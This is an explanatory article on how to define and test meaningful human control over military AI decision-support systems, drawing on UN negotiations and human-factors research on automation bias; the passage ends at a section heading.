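# Testing human control over AI systems in military and nuclear-related decisions

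## What human control over AI advice means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find possible targets and propose actions, and governments promise that people will keep control of the decisions that follow. In an invented example, an officer in a headquarters sees a building marked on a map, with a recommendation to strike it and a confidence score of 91 per cent. The officer has two minutes to approve or refuse. The officer approves, and the log records this as a human decision, even though nothing on the screen explained why the software selected the building.

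Definitions of meaningful human control differ, but the core is that a person who takes part in a decision understands enough, and has enough time and authority, to change its outcome and answer for it. For example, an officer asked to approve an AI system's recommendation to strike a building would need to know what evidence pointed to the building and what stands next to it, and have time to check some of that against another source. Refusal would have to be a practical option within the officer's authority. Somebody would also have to answer for the result, which is hard to ask of a person who had no means of knowing better. The time needed depends on what the officer already knows, and one who had watched the building for a week might need only ten seconds.

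### How advice can settle a decision

AI advice comes from decision support systems, which sort information, assess a situation or recommend an action, and leave the formal decision to a person. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that a weapon still fits this definition if the operator can override it. A weapon can also fit the definition without using AI, as do the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which engineers developed in the 1970s to protect ships from incoming missiles.

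At a panel during a summit on military AI in The Hague, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by whether the software is physically connected to the use of force (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). The software that processes data in an autonomous weapon can also release force, while the output of a decision-support system takes effect only if a person acts on it.

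That human step can leave the officer formally free to approve or reject each target after the software has already made most of the choices. Suppose the software scanned 4,000 buildings and listed twelve. The officer can reject any of the twelve but cannot ask about the other 3,988, one of which may be the real command post. The order of the list determines which buildings the officer reviews while alert at the start of the shift and which while tired at the end. If the summary leaves out a clinic on the ground floor, the officer will weigh the strike without knowing about it.

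How much room remains for human control depends partly on what kind of advice the system gives. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) separates descriptive uses, which collect and organise data, from predictive uses, which estimate what may happen, and prescriptive uses, which recommend a course of action. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the Hague panel, thought current systems were safer for detecting objects than for selecting actions, because people can still catch a mislabelled object in a satellite image later in the process but have much less chance to intervene when a machine selects the action. His reasoning holds for false alarms but not for objects the system misses, because nothing appears on the screen for anyone to dispute.

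The officer also rarely works alone. Schraagen describes targeting as a process that can occupy hundreds of people for months. Involving more people creates more chances to notice a mistake, but also more points at which one team takes another team's software output as established fact.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", meaning the cycle from information to decision to action. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, which is roughly how a crew supervises a Phalanx gun. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. A loitering munition such as the Harpy comes close to this, because it searches an area and dives on an enemy radar that matches its settings without anyone approving the particular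 target.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the vocabulary of the "loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, and argues that modern systems have outgrown it. One of his examples is a car whose adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is defined as driving, but only on it if the loop is defined as keeping the distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. A military system with dozens of linked functions gives officials far more freedom to define the loop to suit themselves.

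The other weakness, which matters more for testing, is that the loop terms describe a person's position but not the quality of what that person does there. The officer with two minutes is in the loop on any definition, but Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", a reassuring presence with no effect on the decision.

### Four stages that software can take over

Research on cockpits, control rooms and other automated workplaces offers a more detailed way to describe human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each one a little, a lot or not at all.

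| Stage | Military example | Who does it in the two-minute case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software steers a drone's camera towards moving vehicles | Software |
| Analysing it | Software labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher | Software |
| Choosing an action | Software ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each | Software, subject to the officer's veto |
| Acting | A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile | People, after the approval |

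The officer can veto the recommendation at the third stage, but the important mistake may have occurred at the second, when the software misidentified a bakery's delivery vans as military traffic. Nobody can find that mistake by examining the recommendation more closely, so the officer needs access to the earlier stages or a colleague who has it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an analyst who used to study images and now checks labels has a different job and can make different mistakes. They therefore judged how far to automate primarily by the effects on people's mental workload, complacency, loss of skills, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The machine's reliability and the consequences of an error were secondary criteria,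 because if a new tool changes what its users notice and remember, how well they decide with it depends on more than the tool's reliability.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "human control" began in an argument about weapons. In 2013 the British government told parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, thought this promise too loose. It argued that someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. A 2011 Ministry of Defence note on doctrine had already described letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 therefore called for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack and set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate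 information about the context, aims and effects of the attack, including why any specific object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

The group was writing about autonomous weapons, but its demand for reasons also applies to the officer's situation. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

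*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), credits the group Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". It describes how the group briefed delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2013 and May 2014, where many states welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion. The phrase spread quickly but became less precise as speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noted that the control might now apply to an attack, a whole weapon system or some of its functions.

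Meaningful human control was applied to decision support only later, as attention moved from the moment of firing to the software that informs it. The 2023 Hague panel disagreed about whether the idea suited this new use. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) valued it as an anchor for legal and ethical duties, and asked whether users have time to deliberate, the information that the law requires them to weigh, and some way of cross-checking the output. Klonowska objected that "control" suggests a person judging independently of the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence on a decision from the human's. She added that the phrase invites a yes-or-no answer about something that changes with circumstances, such as whether the user has one hour or five. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, nonetheless wants meaningful human control to govern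 the development of targets as well as the attack itself. Klonowska's objection is strong against treating control as a box that an official ticks once. It is weaker if control is a matter of degree, which someone must establish for particular users under particular conditions.

### Why the United States says "judgment"

The United States requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Department of Defense (2012) used this phrase in a directive five months before Article 36 published its paper, so the phrase was not originally a rebuttal to that paper. The department kept it when it revised the directive in 2023, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which appears to exclude software that draws up target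 lists but does not fire weapons.

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human involvement varies between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. An automatic gun, for example, does better against an incoming missile than a gunner aiming by hand. The paper also argues that people can have control without exercising judgment, and that a system can carry out their intentions without their control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise little or no judgment if he or she just reflexively approves the strikes it recommends. An Air Force system, on the other hand, takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and does precisely what the pilot would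 want.

Critics object that "appropriate" is too vague to bind anyone, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The complaint is fair, but UNIDIR had conceded that "meaningful" has much the same problem, since people apply it differently to the same facts.

States still disagree about the standard. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of human judgment and control, while the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). A review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states gave their expert group two more years to draft a text and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's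 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome and renewed its call for binding rules.

The two camps barely differ, though, on the officer with two minutes to decide. Article 36 and the American officials both described a person pressing a button because a machine prompted it, and both counted that as a failure. They disagree about whether one standard should bind every state and every weapon. Both sides would need the same evidence to know whether their own standards had been met in a given headquarters.

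### Testing the model and testing people with it

Developers usually test a model alone, running it on cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. Human-factors testing measures how people perform with the system. Evaluators have trained operators use it under realistic workload and time limits, and record the operators' decisions, especially when the system's advice is wrong.

A model's accuracy does not show how well people catch its errors. Imagine that two headquarters use a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, and each receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Officers at the first headquarters catch 40 of the wrong ones and approve the other ten. Officers at the second approve all 50 because they have fallen into automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The first group may also have rejected dozens of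 sound recommendations, and only a trial with people would show how many.

Even the 95 per cent figure should be read with caution. Klonowska asked whether such a figure is compared with a soldier with a gun or with something else, and how far it falls in difficult military conditions. Model tests cannot check some requirements at all. The American directive, for instance, calls for interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and the only way to check this is to test the interfaces with trained operators.

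### Nuclear-adjacent decisions

Few people propose letting software order a nuclear launch. The harder cases are nuclear-adjacent decisions, which stop short of ordering a launch but can lead towards one. A duty officer judges whether a sensor report shows a real missile or a fault. A commander decides whether to raise the alert level of nuclear forces during a crisis, knowing that the other side may notice. A government acts on an intelligence assessment that an adversary has moved its mobile launchers out of their bases. In each case, software could gather information, analyse it or recommend a response well before the person with the authority to launch is involved.

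DiNapoli quotes a 2024 White House framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the rule covers the warnings and assessments that come before a launch order as well as the order itself. But it requires only that a human remain in the loop, so an officer who passes on every automated warning within two minutes, unable to see what produced it, would still meet the requirement.

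## Writing requirements for human control that a test can check

"Operators shall have meaningful control" states a principle but is too vague to test, because two inspectors could watch the same officer approve the same strike and disagree about whether the officer had control. A requirement must be something that a system or its users can visibly fail. Armed forces mostly write requirements when they buy equipment. A notice for a March 2026 briefing by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer who leaves out human control then gives the supplier no reason to design for it and evaluators nothing to test against.

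### From principle to requirement

To make Article 36's demand that operators have adequate information about an attack testable, someone has to decide who needs the information, what that person must be able to do with it, under what conditions, and how reliably. One possible requirement is that the officer who approves a strike can name, with the screen covered, the main evidence for the target and any home, school or clinic within 200 metres. The officer would have to do this in at least 19 cases out of 20, at the busiest rate the headquarters plans for, in the last hour of a shift. These figures are invented, and a military lawyer might want 500 metres for a large bomb. But with specific figures, the lawyer can dispute a particular number, and an evaluator with a list of questions can check whether officers meet the requirement.

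A requirement for human control has to describe what a person can do, but it can easily end up describing the machine by mistake. For example, an evaluator can check a requirement that the display show the evidence behind each recommendation, but the supplier could meet it by adding a panel that no officer ever has time to open.

### What people need in order to have control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), an influential philosophical paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others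 can fairly hold them responsible.

Evaluators can test tracking by changing the facts in a test scene. If a commander's reasons include sparing clinics, evaluators can add a clinic and see whether the recommendation changes. Software with no data on clinics will recommend the same strike. Tracing can fail when knowledge is split between people. For example, an engineer knows that the model performs badly on images of snow, and an officer knows that it snowed last night, but nobody knows both. Both conditions are broad enough to cover a self-driving car, so they are hard to use alone. Somebody must first list the reasons that count as relevant, and neither condition specifies how many minutes an officer needs to decide.

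Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, started from the operator instead. Their 2019 paper for NATO, *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems and the Challenges of Achieving It*, identifies factors on which control depends, including time, freedom of choice, and understanding of both the system and the situation. Such a list is closer to a test plan because an evaluator can remove one factor at a time and observe the effect. For example, an officer who understands both the system and the situation but has only thirty seconds may do no better than one who understands neither.

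A NATO research group, HFM-330, considered human control across the whole organisation, not just by the operator. NATO released the group's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control over AI-Based Systems*, on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but not on what it means in practice, Nordic Defence Sector reported. The group treats control as part of a complex "socio-technical system", meaning people and technology working together, rather than as a simple attribute. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that builds on the group's work, describes dividing functions between people and AI according to the requirements of performance, safety, law and ethics.

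On this model, a headquarters can lose control without anyone changing the software, for instance by cutting the night shift from six reviewers to two. A requirement therefore has to state the staffing, training and procedures it assumes, and evaluators have to repeat the test when those change.

All three accounts grew largely out of concern about systems that act with some autonomy. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends the idea to software that only advises. It starts from the ICRC's 2021 condition for autonomous weapons, roughly that people can judge whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets and can intervene if it is not. The main danger from advice is that it gives people a false picture, so the paper's parallel condition requires decision-makers to be able to judge whether what the software perceived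 is true, form their own informed view of its recommendation, estimate what would happen if they acted on that recommendation, and filter the software's output.

They argue that the human's most important role here is to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the system cannot catch itself. If the officer is not in a position to catch them, the officer's signature is part of a "procedural façade of control". They propose interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure.

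Amoroso and colleagues also separate two causes of time pressure. Sometimes the situation leaves little time, as when a missile is already in flight, and sometimes superiors create the pressure by expecting people to match the speed of the software. Their example of the second is the Israeli army's alleged use of AI to generate targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source believed that commanders judged staff by how many targets they produced, and another described spending about 20 seconds on each. The distinction is useful even if these accounts are inaccurate. Commanders can reduce the pressure they create, for example by lowering a quota, so a requirement about time should bind them as well as the software.

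### What current rules demand

Official rules contain much of the same material but almost no thresholds. The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. Its interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Evaluators could test each of these requirements, but they would have to set the pass marks themselves.

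The UN talks described the human role in more detail. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which a Group of Governmental Experts worked on for three years, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons in the version circulated in December 2025. A human would assess the legal obligations. Those responsible would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and the system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Under the text, states should also run realistic simulations, provide understandable interfaces, and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

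That last clause is the most relevant to operator trials, but it is weak because it uses "should" and does not specify how much bias is too much. The draft's provisions on bias previously used the words "detect, correct or mitigate", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The loss of "detect" is unfortunate for testers, because a state that has never measured automation bias among its own operators cannot know whether it has prevented any.

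A later draft, from July 2026, included provisions for testing in realistic and variable environments and for weapons whose functioning is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC called the life-cycle provisions essential to making human control meaningful (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026), and Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted traceability and explainability kept. One delegation spoke in support of the provision on automation bias in the group's final week, according to a United Nations transcript.

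The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "monumental" when he presented it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, so the drafts are not a reliable guide to the wording states accepted. The accepted wording may also create no new obligations. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript.

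The UN text concerns autonomous weapons, but it may also cover some advisory software. Under the report's definition, such a weapon can consist of several pieces of equipment "operating together" if together they can find, choose and attack a target without the operator stepping in. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that, read literally, this definition could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. Software that only ever advises a human crew would still fall outside the definition.

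The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It has the widest scope of the three because it covers military AI in general. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. These states also commit to defining each system's uses, testing it rigorously for those uses, and keeping its design and data open to audit by their own defence staff. A government could meet the training commitment with just a short presentation, unless it also had to test whether trained officers catch more errors than untrained ones.

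### Six requirements and their tests

The table lists six requirements drawn from these accounts and rules. It divides Boardman and Butcher's freedom of choice into two requirements, alternatives and authority to refuse, because an officer may be free to reject a strike but have no other course of action to propose.

| Requirement | Observable test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Time:** the reviewer has as long as trained people need to find errors | Send recommendations at the busiest planned rate and log how long each review takes | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows, and reviewers miss more errors |
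| **Information:** the reviewer can see the evidence, its age and what is near the target | Cover the screen after a decision and ask what supported it and whom the strike could harm | The reviewer can cite only the confidence score |
| **Understanding:** the reviewer knows when the system tends to be wrong | Show a mixture of easy and difficult cases and ask which recommendations need extra checking | The reviewer trusts all of them equally |
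| **Alternatives:** the reviewer can choose something the system did not propose, including waiting | Include cases in which the best option is missing from the system's list | The reviewer always picks from the list |
| **Authority to refuse:** a refusal takes effect and does not count against the reviewer | Include strikes that the reviewer ought to refuse, and follow each refusal up the chain of command | Refusing takes a written justification while approving takes one click, or superiors overrule refusals without new evidence |
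| **Traceability:** an investigator can establish who knew what and who decided | Give the records to an outside team and ask it to reconstruct the decision | The record holds a name, a time and the word "approved" |

A headquarters has to meet all six requirements at once. If evaluators test them separately, an officer may pass the information test when given an hour per target, and pass the time test by ignoring most of the information. Amoroso and colleagues point out that people may spend the time they gain from faster software, or more, on verifying its answer, especially if they cannot see how the software reached it. Evaluators should therefore check the requirements in the same session, with the same people and workload.

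The test of authority is the easiest to fake, because officers in an exercise know that no real colonel is waiting for the target list and may refuse more freely than they would in a war. Evaluators can bring in the actual commander, but they should also read the rules on promotion and performance, since a unit that rewards staff for the number of targets they approve discourages them from refusing.

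### How much time is enough

Time is the easiest requirement for planners to check with arithmetic. Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a pace that press reports gave for strikes on Iran in 2026, and a proper review takes one person 30 minutes. The reviews would take 500 person-hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Twenty reviewers working one shift each would have a total of 160 hours, or 9.6 minutes per target.

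Reviewers would have 9.6 minutes for each target only if nobody took a break and targets arrived evenly. With the 20 reviewers spread over three shifts, about seven are on duty at any time. If 100 recommendations arrive in one hour, those seven have 4.2 minutes for each. If the rules require two people to review every target independently, the average over the day falls to 4.8 minutes. At the 20 seconds per target described in Gaza, a single reviewer could approve all 1,000 in about five and a half hours.

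Earlier vetting reduces the review time needed. Suppose analysts had fully examined 700 of the targets in the preceding months, and each of these needs only a five-minute check that nothing has changed. The total falls to about 208 hours, or 26 shifts. The same 20 reviewers would then have about 20 minutes for each of the 300 new targets, well above 9.6 minutes but still short of 30. This saving is justified only if the five-minute check examines the target's current state. Confirming only that the target is still in the database would not reveal that a barracks has since become a school.

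The 30 minutes is an assumption that a trial can replace with a measurement. Evaluators could give trained reviewers target files, some containing known errors, and vary the time allowed. Suppose reviewers find 30% of the errors in two minutes, 70% in ten minutes, 90% in 30 minutes, and still 90% in an hour. Thirty minutes would then be a defensible requirement for files of that kind, and choosing ten minutes would mean accepting that reviewers miss 30% of the errors instead of 10%.

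The requirement can also limit the number of targets. If 20 people have 160 hours a day between them and each review takes 30 minutes, they can review 320 targets a day. A headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 can find more reviewers, vet targets earlier or strike fewer of them. If it does none of these and still describes every strike as subject to human review, a tester can show by calculation, before running a trial with officers, that it has failed its own requirement.

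### Is the phrase too vague to test?

After more than a decade of debate, there is still no agreed way to measure meaningful human control. The summary of a NATO symposium on information warfare called for researchers to develop "robust evaluation metrics" for it, which implies that they did not yet have them. A table of six requirements does not solve this problem, because states can still disagree about the thresholds. One state could require 30 minutes per target and another 30 seconds, and both could claim that their officers had passed a test of human control.

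The best reply is that inspectors routinely test for qualities with vague names. "Roadworthy" is no more precise than "meaningful", yet a garage can test a car's brakes and tyres without defining the word. Thresholds are also less arbitrary than they look if the state has to justify them by results. The state that chose 30 seconds would have to show that its officers catch wrong recommendations in that time. It would probably find that they do not for anything more complicated than an incoming missile.

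That answers most of the objection, but someone still has to decide how many missed errors are tolerable. Trial results can't settle that, but they can show how often errors are missed, so that a minister who accepts one missed error in ten does so knowingly. The tests also measure protection against mistakes better than they measure the moral side of control. An officer might catch every error and still treat the deaths of the people in the building as somebody else's responsibility.

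### Can people exercise control in advance?

Other critics accept testing but doubt that the officer at the screen is the right person to test. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise control earlier. In its statement, Türkiye rejected any reading that would require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

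This position has a good argument behind it, whatever the motives of the governments that use it. A captain who allows a ship's gun to fire only at fast incoming objects, in one stretch of open sea, for one hour, has made most of the important decisions before anything appears on the radar. Requiring a sailor to approve each shot would add delay, which could get the crew killed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is compatible with this, since it requires the system to respond to people's reasons but doesn't require anyone to press a button at the time. Van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, likewise treats control as something several people exercise over a long period, both before and during an operation.

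Advance control works only as long as the assumptions behind it hold. SIPRI and the ICRC warned in a joint report (2020) that autonomy puts distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. Circumstances can change in between. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying civilians. If a rule made the bus a target while it carried soldiers, a later attack under that rule could kill civilians even though nobody had broken it.

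How much people decided in advance also matters. In den Bosch usefully distinguished two cases when he explained the UN definition to delegates. Planners may pick out a particular formation of vehicles themselves, or they may approve only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and let the system decide which objects belong to it. In the second case, the system chooses the targets under a policy the planners set.

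The argument from advance control has a further problem when applied to decision support, because a government that requires an officer to approve a recommended strike usually presents that officer as a safeguard. If the software's design and the rules of engagement are sufficient, the government can claim control on that basis without citing the officer's approval. But a government that relies on the officer to catch what the designers missed has to test whether the officer can do so.

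Control through design needs its own tests. The planners who set the limits need time, information and authority as much as the officer does, although they may have weeks instead of minutes. Evaluators can also make one of the planners' assumptions false during an exercise, for example by moving civilians into an area that the rules treat as empty, and see whether the system stops, alerts someone or continues to recommend strikes.

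## The known ways in which human oversight fails

Decades of research on cockpits, control rooms and laboratory simulators show that people who supervise machines fail in fairly predictable ways. A tester who knows these failures can build cases that provoke each one. The table lists the conditions that worsen each failure and the behaviour that should make a tester suspect it.

| Failure | What makes it worse | How it shows |
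|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The aid is usually right, and contrary evidence takes effort to open | Operators approve a recommendation that another source on their screen contradicts |
| Missing what the system did not flag | Operators treat the list of alerts as the whole picture | Operators overlook objects that they find easily when working without the aid |
| Complacency (checking an automated task too rarely) | Other tasks compete for attention | Long gaps between looks at the raw data |
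| Loss of situation awareness | Long spells of watching with nothing to do | Operators take over slowly and cannot explain what is happening |
| Loss of skill | Months without practice, or recruits who never did the job by hand | Staff perform worse without the software than their predecessors did |
| Anchoring (staying close to the first answer seen) | The recommendation appears before the evidence | Operators' estimates cluster around the system's figure |
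| Distrust and algorithm aversion (rejecting advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement) | Frequent false alarms, or a recent visible mistake | Operators silence alerts or reject sound advice |
| Routine approval | Quotas, long queues, and refusals that cost extra work | Hard cases get no more time than easy ones |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Several people check the same thing and see each other's verdicts | Second reviewers almost never reverse the first |

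### Following wrong advice and missing what was not flagged

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike because the software recommended it, even though a drone image on the next screen shows a school. An error of omission occurs when the officer misses a missile launcher because the software did not flag it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes a study with the same design and figures. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that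 the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them.

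The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students working alone. On the other 12, they gave about 5.6 correct responses, compared with 11.8 for the students working alone. The aid is an improvement if all mistakes are equally serious, but in targeting, one of those 12 might be a school mistaken for a military target.

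On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. However, those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Officers could therefore give reassuring answers to a questionnaire about how reliable they think their software is and still follow its mistakes.

Later experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice for three reasons. Some never look at the contradicting evidence, some look and discount it, and some look without taking it in. An evaluator can identify the first group by logging which images each officer opened. To distinguish the other two, the evaluator has to ask officers afterwards what the images showed.

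### Divided attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the automated task for attention. In a central experiment from 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants steer and manage fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Participants who only monitored the engine detected failures well in both conditions.

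This looks more like a reasonable way to divide attention than laziness, since the steering needed constant correction and the engine usually didn't. The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. An officer may therefore pass a test of reviewing recommendations in a quiet room, with no radio traffic or questions from colleagues, but fail the same test on an ordinary night shift.

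### People who only watch

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants solved car-navigation problems at five levels of automation, ranging from no help to an expert system that chose the route. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Those who had relied on more automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.84, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

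Participants could still perceive the relevant facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching a solution. An officer might similarly report that a convoy has stopped at a bridge without realising that it has stopped because the bridge is down.

Pooled results from 18 experiments show a similar trade-off. More automation improved routine performance, but tended to reduce awareness and worsen recovery from failures. The harm was most likely once software moved from analysing information to choosing actions, the second and third of the four stages Parasuraman and colleagues described. Individual results vary, though. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with 30 participants, Endsley and David Kaber found that people had better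 awareness when software selected the option. They still recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves.

Laboratory findings may also transfer poorly to experienced crews. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, argue that researchers should move away from constrained, artificial tasks, because the standard models of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. These experiments are therefore better used to decide what to test than to predict error rates at a particular headquarters.

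Monitoring is hardest when the system acts faster than people can follow. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says there is "no expectation" that people on the loop in such conditions can intervene before an error occurs. They may still be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. A tester could therefore measure how many wrong shots the crew of a fast defensive gun allows after the first one.

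Operators lose skill more slowly than awareness, but skill takes longer to restore. A ten-minute briefing might tell an officer what is happening tonight, but it cannot teach the officer to read radar images. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that people usually have to intervene when something has already gone wrong, so they may need to be especially skilled at the work that automation has stopped them practising. People who joined after the software arrived may never have learned to do that work. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Endsley also listed the decline of manual skills among the harms of AI.

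A trial held in the month the software arrives cannot detect this loss of skill, because the staff are still in practice. Evaluators need a record of how well staff did the job before the software arrived, and have to retest staff on the same task without it a year or two later.

### The first answer on the screen

Anchoring occurs when a figure that people see first shifts their own estimate towards it, even if they reject that figure. Suppose an officer would have estimated from the images alone that 15 civilians were in a building. If the software first displays an estimate of four, the officer may study the images carefully and still settle on six. An evaluator who counts only approvals and refusals would record this as independent judgement.

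*AI guardrails for human use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how people start from the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Extra time for review may not help much if an officer spends it looking for reasons why the AI's recommendation was right.

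Experience only partly protects people from over-relying on automation. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced seemed most likely to follow them. In one comparison of pilots, the more experienced were more prone to errors of omission. Evaluators can measure anchoring by comparing estimates from officers who have not yet seen the software's answer with estimates from officers who saw it first.

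### Too little trust

Operators can also fail by ignoring a system when it is right. For example, a sensor might watch 10,000 vehicles a month, ten of which are hostile. If it flags all ten and 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and only 9% of its alarms will be real. A guard who dismisses every alarm will be right 91% of the time but will let through all ten hostile vehicles.

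Slides from a 2021 National Academies presentation call this the "cry wolf" effect and contrast it with complacency, because here people trust automation less than its reliability warrants. The sensor in the example is 99% accurate on harmless vehicles, but the number of false alarms per real one in the guard's actual working conditions better predicts how the guard will behave.

Algorithm aversion can develop without many false alarms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who popularised the term in 2015, found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In other experiments on automated aids, a failure also changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did.

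Rejecting sound recommendations is easy to mistake for good oversight. A headquarters that rejects 30% of an AI system's recommendations seems to be exercising control, but if only 5% of the recommendations are wrong, most of those rejections are mistakes. Evaluators have to count both the sound recommendations that officers reject and the wrong ones they approve. The same officer may make both errors in one shift, for instance by ignoring an alarm that is often false and then accepting a target list without checking it.

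### Why a better system can leave its errors less often caught

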